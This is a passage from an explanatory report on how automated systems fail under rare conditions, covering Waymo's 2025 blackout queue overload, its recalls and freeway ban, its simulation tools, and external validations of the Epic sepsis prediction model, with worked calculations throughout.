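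requests waiting = (2,400 − 1,200) × t

wait for a new request = requests waiting ÷ 1,200 = t hours

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits about 30 minutes. Each further minute of the surge adds another minute to the wait. If demand then falls back to 800 requests an hour, the assistants can clear only 400 waiting requests an hour, so the backlog lasts another hour and a half. A slow recovery like this may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended service, though the company was also still trying to get its cars off the streets.

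The example is simplified. A waiting car sends no further requests about other intersections, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block the cars behind it, some of which may then need help too.

Ordinary days give little warning of an overload. If 800 requests an hour arrive at random, a standard queueing formula implies that only about one in 500 has to wait. Demand could rise by 300 an hour without creating a lasting backlog, but the queue keeps growing if demand stays above 1,200. As with power station outages, the average is a poor guide to the risk, because one three-hour surge a year would raise it only to about 800.5 requests an hour.

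The distribution shift in the blackout was mainly a change in dependence. A single dark signal was a familiar input, and the automated driving system had a rule for it. Normally, cars send requests to remote staff largely independently of one another. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to send requests at once, and they all relied on the same staff.

As in other common-cause failures, the problem also affected the backup. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests, which had left cars blocking roads, also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Dispatchers therefore had trouble reporting the blocked roads.

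### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

Ambulance staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. to have the stalled car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. Meanwhile, firefighters were heading to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to keep their vehicles out of the area, but a Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

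Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The blackout was already straining emergency services, with about 40% more calls than usual to 911 and 58% more to the fire department.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thinks 42 is an undercount, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself.

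An emergency activation on 8 June 2025 had given an earlier warning. Dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. A Waymo product director explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there do not need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now also triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. SFCTA lists more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

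In the queue example, the fix would have to eliminate three-quarters of the 1,600 extra requests an hour to stop the backlog from growing. But Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and dropping them removes a human check when other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. A mistake in how the ADS handles blackouts could then affect every car in the region at once, so the new behaviour needs its own stress test.

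The fix also applies only to dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, and public shuttles got caught in the jam. This time the mayor pointed to heavy traffic and crowds, and he wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough."

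Waymo can also take its cars off the road before an expected disruption. It agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November 2026 ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing in advance works for storms, which meteorologists can forecast, but not for a substation fire or an earthquake.

### Hearings and new rules

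San Francisco has little power to regulate robotaxis, so its officials have relied on hearings and appeals to the state. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later.

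Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 had been on duty and served only the blackout area, each would have had up to 12 cars to look after. Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or how long stalled cars blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its capacity is now adequate.

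California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The DMV can also order a company to run fewer cars. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

The rules require reports on immobilised vehicles, including whether several stalled at once and whether any blocked an emergency vehicle. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a vehicle counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Over 96% of the December stops would not meet that definition, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car that waits half an hour for a remote assistant's answer could block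 an ambulance without appearing in these reports. The CPUC collects data on such stops, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

A new state law, SB 1246, addresses the overload more directly. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), its main requirements are that companies have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, tell local authorities immediately about a fleetwide failure that may create a hazard, and send technicians to cars that remote staff cannot recover.

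The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), also requires enough staff to respond immediately to every request. In the queue example, that would mean at least 120 assistants during the surge instead of 60. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

The law has two weaknesses as protection against rare events. Each company works out the maximum number of sessions from its own hazard analysis, so a company that overlooks a citywide blackout will plan for too few. The staffing duty also does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, and such a failure is quite likely in a major earthquake.

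### Testing the whole fleet

Simulating one car at a time would probably have missed the fault. In such a simulation, the tester has to set how long a remote assistant takes to answer. If the tester picks ten seconds, based on ordinary records, the simulated car waits ten seconds at the dark signal and then crosses in every run. A tester who set the delay to 30 minutes would learn that the car stays in the road while it waits, but not that a blackout could cause such a delay or how many cars it would affect.

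A fleet-level stress test would calculate the delay instead of assuming it:

1. Place several hundred simulated cars on a map of the city and switch off a third of its traffic signals.
2. Let each car send requests as often as the real ADS does.
3. Put the requests in a queue for a realistic number of remote assistants, who also have to serve the company's other cities.
4. Keep each car where it is until it gets an answer, and let it block the traffic behind it.
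5. Record the waiting times, the number of stationary cars and the delays to emergency vehicles.
6. Repeat with more cars, more dark signals, fewer staff and a failing phone network, to find where the backlog starts to grow.

A simple calculation could have given a first warning. If 800 cars each reached ten dark signals an hour and sent a request at one in five of them, they would add 1,600 requests an hour, enough to cause the surge in the queue example. With 200 cars, they would add 400, which the assistants could only just handle. A confirmation rule can therefore work for a small fleet and fail for a large one with the same software. Waymo says its protocol was effective in smaller outages and that it is now adapting the protocol to the fleet's current size.

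Before the blackout, in a paper dated 14 October 2025, Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-authors proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disputed that the blackout was an obscure edge case, saying that "California loses power all the time."

Simulations also need to be combined with drills, because a simulation can't show whether a dispatcher will reach someone who knows what to do. Koopman suggested holding mock disasters at Waymo's test sites and inviting city officials. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, as well as tabletop exercises and, if a city requests them, road exercises. SB 1246 does not require such drills.

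Koopman also wants regulators to demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights and phone networks while also causing fires, road damage and evacuations. A car without a connection cannot reach remote assistants, however many are on duty, so it would have to handle these conditions by itself.

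The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the same issue in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state in which an automated driving system leaves a car when it cannot continue the trip. Stopping in a traffic lane may be reasonable for one car on an ordinary day, but it is much more dangerous when hundreds do it on evacuation routes.

No test could cover every possible earthquake, but a company could provide evidence for a narrower claim, such as that if all signals and phone connections fail, at least 99% of its cars will leave the traffic lanes within five minutes wherever there is space to pull over. It could cut the connection to real cars on a test track to check how each one behaves, then simulate the whole fleet to see whether cars would head for the same spaces. It would also need a plan for streets with no space, where people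 might have to move the cars by hand.

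## Waymo's simulated rare scenarios and its recalls of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, two months after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced a simulator that can generate situations its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It had already recalled its fleet over school buses in December 2025, and by the end of November 2026 it had also done so over flooded roads, freeway construction zones and closed freeway lanes. The hazards behind these recalls are much more common than the simulator's examples, but a car still encounters each of them on only a tiny share of its miles.

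### How the Waymo World Model generates a scene

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, given what has happened so far and what the car does next. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic 3D environments. Waymo says most driving simulators learn only from the road data their developers collect. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can simulate how things look and move even if Waymo's cars have never recorded them.

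Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, however. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, giving the car a cloud of points with precise depths. Waymo therefore trained the model further to generate readings matching those of its own lidar sensors, as well as camera images. The two have to agree, so if the camera image shows a sofa floating ten metres ahead, the lidar points should put it at ten metres too.

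Generating both kinds of data lets testers include perception in the simulation, which the Autoware tests described earlier left out.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can change what the car does. Starting from a recorded trip, they can find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- They can change the layout, by moving other road users, switching traffic signals or altering the road.
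- They can type a request in ordinary language for a different time of day, different weather or an entirely synthetic scene.

Older methods reconstruct a 3D scene from a recording, and the images degrade if the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The World Model fills in what the cameras didn't see. The result looks consistent, but the filled-in parts are a guess about what was there. A tester interested in a hidden side street has to decide what to put in it.

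The model can also turn dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the scene comes from a real place. A more efficient version of the model handles longer scenes, such as a car squeezing past a stopped vehicle on a freeway while fast traffic goes by.

Waymo's simulated scenarios include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a drive out of a raging fire, and a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water with floating furniture. Others show a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

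### What Waymo published about accuracy

In its announcement, Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" but gives no measurements of their accuracy and doesn't report how many of the scenes the ADS handled safely. The videos are good evidence that the model can draw a flooded street, but much weaker evidence that a car would behave the same way on a real flooded street as in the simulation.

A more informative check would use recordings of real events that the model had not seen in training. Engineers would give the model the first few seconds of each recording, let it generate the rest, and compare the car's behaviour in the two versions. If the car brakes 40 metres from an obstacle in the recording and 38 metres from it in the simulation, the simulation is probably good enough for that hazard. If it brakes at 15 metres in the simulation, something is wrong with the generated data.

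Nobody can run this check on an event that no car has recorded. Waymo has many lidar readings from dry streets and presumably very few from flooded ones. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so that few return, and a model that learned about floods mainly from videos could easily get this wrong. The accuracy of generated scenes is therefore hardest to establish for the rare events that testers most need to simulate. Checking milder cases, such as shallow water on a test track, helps, but testers still have to extrapolate to deep water.

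The simulated scenes also have no probabilities attached, so they can show how a car behaves in a flood but not how often it will encounter one.

Waymo has not published which scenarios it ran before each software release, so outsiders can't tell from the recalls whether the World Model missed a hazard or whether more simulation would have prevented any particular event.

### Four recalls

Waymo reported the recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Because Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, it can carry out such a recall by sending them new software or changing where they drive, without bringing them into a garage.

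The first three rows below come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* *25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026). The last row comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Recall | Hazard | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
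| 26E026, May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy still in development when Waymo filed |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy still in development |

In each of the first three filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect, as expected in a fleet that shares software.

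### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the NHTSA filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on, and the water was too deep. A car entering such water can lose control, according to the filing. Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

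A simple calculation shows why slowing down is a poor compromise. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep. Stopping is better if

p × (harm of driving into deep water) > harm of stopping

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever the probability p that the water is deep is above 2%. If slowing down halves the harm of driving in, the car should still stop whenever p is above 4%. Stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, so a car that stopped for every puddle would also be dangerous. But when a car has classed water as possibly impassable, p is probably well above both thresholds.

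### Construction zones and closed lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

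The software update that followed improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one. According to the NHTSA filing, Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

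More incidents followed. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed this recall on Thursday 19 November and knew of no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

Reported events totalled 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, so the June update did not eliminate the problem. The totals are not enough to judge how much it helped, because the fleet was larger by the autumn, the two filings may define incidents differently, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. An outsider would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

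The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if each incident had an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Cars stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that they were blocking it. An existing feature made them get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, so they drove past while the stop arm was still out.

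The feature had been in the software for some time and caused this behaviour only when a change elsewhere gave it a bad prediction to act on. The defect would probably not have shown up in tests of the feature by itself, or in the tens of millions of miles that cars had driven with the old prediction method.

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after one reported incident in Georgia. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that there had very likely been other incidents. The faulty release had reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the last car received the fix on 17 November. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations, issued for violations between 25 September and 14 November, to the defect. At two million miles a week from the release to the final fix, that is about one citation per 1.5 million miles, and police and cameras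 will not have caught every violation.

Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car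 did, and nobody crashed.

The November update alone couldn't have prevented this, because it corrected a priority in the software, and the wrong answer in January came from a person. Human drivers often do this too, as the five other vehicles did. Waymo's safety board considered the human rate of violations before deciding on the recall.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo completed the fix. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, adds that NHTSA's incident total is confidential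 and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't by itself mean that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 55%. If the fleet grew, the rate per mile would have fallen further. Even so, incidents would still be happening at 45% of the earlier weekly rate, and NHTSA is also asking what caused the later ones.

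### Seeing, ranking and responding

The recalls involve different failures, and each needs a different kind of test.

| Failure | Example | What a test must include |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the hazard | Cars pass ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Realistic camera and lidar data |
| The car recognises the hazard but ranks it below something else | Cars leave a stopped school bus to avoid blocking it | Both demands in the same scene |
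| The car recognises the hazard but responds wrongly | A car slows for deep water and drives on | A rule that counts slowing without stopping as a failure |

Waymo says that in the Bay Area incursions of 18 May, its software may have prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognize the zone, or both.

Faults in ranking are hard to find because they depend on combinations. As with grid outages, the number of combinations grows quickly, and a list of 50 hazards has 1,225 pairs. Many pairs are harmless or absurd, but a person or a search algorithm has to decide which ones matter. A school bus is an obvious hazard to list, but it is much less obvious to include a case where the software classifies the car as blocking the bus, which became dangerous only after the August 2025 update.

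Testers can find wrong responses more easily once they have defined the right one. A simulator that scores only collisions might pass a car that drives slowly into a flood, especially if the simulated water doesn't push the car. Waymo's announcement does not describe how the World Model handles the force of water on a car.

Waymo issued another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying the directions of a police officer who was then temporarily blocked from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this on 6 November. The fault depends on how the car uses an instruction after the person who gave it is out of view, so a single image would not reveal it. A test has to show the officer giving a signal and then hide the officer, for example behind a passing truck.

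Testers need another kind of simulation for the January incident in Austin, because it must include the remote assistant. If the simulated assistant always answers correctly, every simulated car will stay behind the bus. Testers could instead make the assistant answer wrongly in 1% of runs and check whether the car acts on the wrong answer even when the bus's stop arm is clearly visible to its cameras.

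### Restricting where and when cars drive

Repairing and validating driving software takes weeks or months, but Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood. It used weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps to keep them off faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. These restrictions narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system may operate. Narrowing the domain reduces how often a car encounters the condition that triggers the defect, but it doesn't fix the defect.

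Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and meets a dangerously flooded road once per million miles, or four times a week. If the restrictions prevent 90% of these encounters, the fleet will still have one every two and a half weeks, and the car involved will respond as badly as before.

A restriction's effectiveness depends on how well the company can predict the condition it is meant to avoid. Weather forecasts and maps of low-lying roads can help it predict some floods, but not one caused by a burst water main on a dry day. A ban on freeways is much more reliable because the company knows where the freeways are, and a car that never enters one cannot drive into a closed freeway lane.

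Restrictions deprive passengers of part of the service, and a car that avoids a freeway has to use streets with more intersections and pedestrians. NHTSA treats the flood restrictions as temporary. In its letter acknowledging the recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

### The California freeway ban

California's DMV set a stricter limit on 11 November 2026, when it wrote a freeway ban into Waymo's permit. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the department considered driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Burlingame incidents that led to the ban to 5 November, but they are probably the same three incidents that the recall documents date to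 9 November.

An incident on Interstate 280 also contributed. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car briefly drove on the shoulder while trying to pass them.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year in California. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that California's ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, but that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists.

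The restriction stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo says it is working with the state to resume freeway service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes.

By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 6,000 passes without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 2,000. The passes would have to be at many different closures, since repeated passes of one would reveal little about the others. A simulator could produce that variety quickly, and in this case Waymo can check the generated scenes against plenty of real road works.

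### How the crash rate can be low all the same

Waymo's latest crash comparison found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and the company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers.

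The basic calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile in the same areas)

If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance in which Waymo's cars had 5, the reduction would be 95%. But chance could produce 5 crashes if the expected number were anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true reduction could be between 88% and 98%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

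The human crash rate is harder to measure. Unreported minor collisions make people look safer than they are, so figures for serious crashes are more reliable than figures for minor ones. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also calculates the comparison itself. Bryan Reimer's objection that old miles were driven by a somewhat different car applies particularly well to the school bus defect, which one software release introduced after about 100 million miles of driving.

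None of these criticisms seems strong enough to turn an 82% reduction into an increase. But the comparison could hardly have revealed the failures behind the recalls. A car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes, which slightly lowers the crash rate. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so even a fatal crash in a closed freeway lane would not have counted.

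An average crash rate can hide a dangerous condition even when that condition causes crashes. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles in all conditions, or 100 crashes over 100 million miles. Over the same distance, an automated fleet has one crash per 10 million miles in ordinary conditions but 50 per million in unusual ones, which make up 0.1% of the distance. The fleet would have about 15 crashes in total, 85% fewer than the human drivers, even though its crash rate in unusual conditions is 50 times theirs.

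| Conditions | Miles | Human crashes | Automated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 million | 99.9 | 10 |
| Unusual | 0.1 million | 0.1 | 5 |
| All | 100 million | 100 | 15 |

The fleet has 85% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but 50 times as many in unusual conditions. Keeping it out of those conditions would prevent a third of its crashes and reduce its mileage by 0.1%. A regulator can therefore accept that the cars are safer on average and still bar them from places where they keep failing.

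Failures that are rare per mile also become more frequent as a fleet grows. In October 2025, Waymo was driving two million miles a week, so a fault that occurs once every 10 million miles would have appeared about every five weeks. By spring 2026, Waymo was driving roughly four million miles a week, and the same fault would have appeared about every two and a half weeks, even if the software and the average crash rate had not changed.

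If failures continue after a repair, the repair may not have worked, or a larger fleet may be meeting the hazard more often. To tell which, investigators need to know how often cars met each hazard and how often they failed. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, but the public has no count of the stopped school buses and closed lanes they have handled correctly.

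## The Epic sepsis model outside the hospitals where it was built

Outside researchers can often count a clinical prediction model's successes as well as its failures, unlike a robotaxi fleet's, because hospital records contain each patient's score and what happened to the patient afterwards. Researchers have used such records to check the Epic sepsis model, which is widely used to warn of sepsis. On ordinary patients in an ordinary year, it did much worse than its developer had reported.

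In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to government figures cited by Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes.

### From a patient's record to an alert

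Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*). That version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input from the record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk score.

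The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but produces more false alerts. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives an example from a different model at an emergency department in Ohio. A low threshold would have caught almost every case but produced 147 alerts a day, about 2% of them correct. A higher threshold would have caught 84% of cases and produced 29 alerts a day, 20% of them correct.

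### The Michigan validation of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

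They also examined alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model produced alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have missed 82%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations, 12% of those with an alert and 5.4% of those without, so the presence or absence of an alert gave doctors little information.

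Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have flagged 183 septic patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

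The point about thresholds is correct, but it doesn't show that the model performed well. AUROC compares patients' scores directly, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Finding the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time is a real benefit, but it would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient.

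The disagreement about what counts as sepsis is more serious. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and are probably inaccurate. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies.

### Different patients, different definitions

Changing the definition of sepsis can substantially change the AUROC for the same model and patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition generally used by researchers, and 0.85 under a public health surveillance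 definition. The number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

Different definitions of sepsis don't fully explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied the Sepsis-3 definition at four health systems, and the original model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between hospitals can therefore produce a gap that large.

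An earlier study compared the original model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

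The Massachusetts results support that explanation. The revised model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. The model will have a lower AUROC at a hospital with fewer such visits, even if it works just as well on each kind of patient.

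### When the inputs contain the doctor's opinion

Another weakness of the original model was that it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, and the model's inputs also included antibiotics.

In an invented example, doctors have ordered antibiotics for 60% of septic patients and 10% of the others by the time the software calculates the scores. The model ranks every patient with an order above every patient without one, and otherwise ranks patients at random. A septic patient wins the comparison outright if only that patient has an order, and wins half the time if both or neither have one:

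AUROC = 0.6 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.75

Among patients without an order, the AUROC is 0.5, so the model predicts sepsis no better than chance in patients whose doctors have not yet noticed anything.

The Epic sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before septic patients received treatments or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). With data from before a blood culture order, its accuracy was around 53%, HealthITAnalytics reports. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

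This kind of leakage also makes a model less likely to work at other hospitals. Hospitals differ in how soon their doctors order antibiotics and for whom, so a model that depends on those habits may fail at a new hospital even if its patients are no different.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The pandemic was a much more sudden shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the original model's alerts in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. The study aligned the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

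| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled, and total alerts rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

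Part of the increase came from cancelled operations, which removed healthier patients from the wards. But even if none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must have come from an increase in the number of patients who set off alerts.

The alerts may have correctly identified these patients as being in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but they note that even correct alerts could be unhelpful because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

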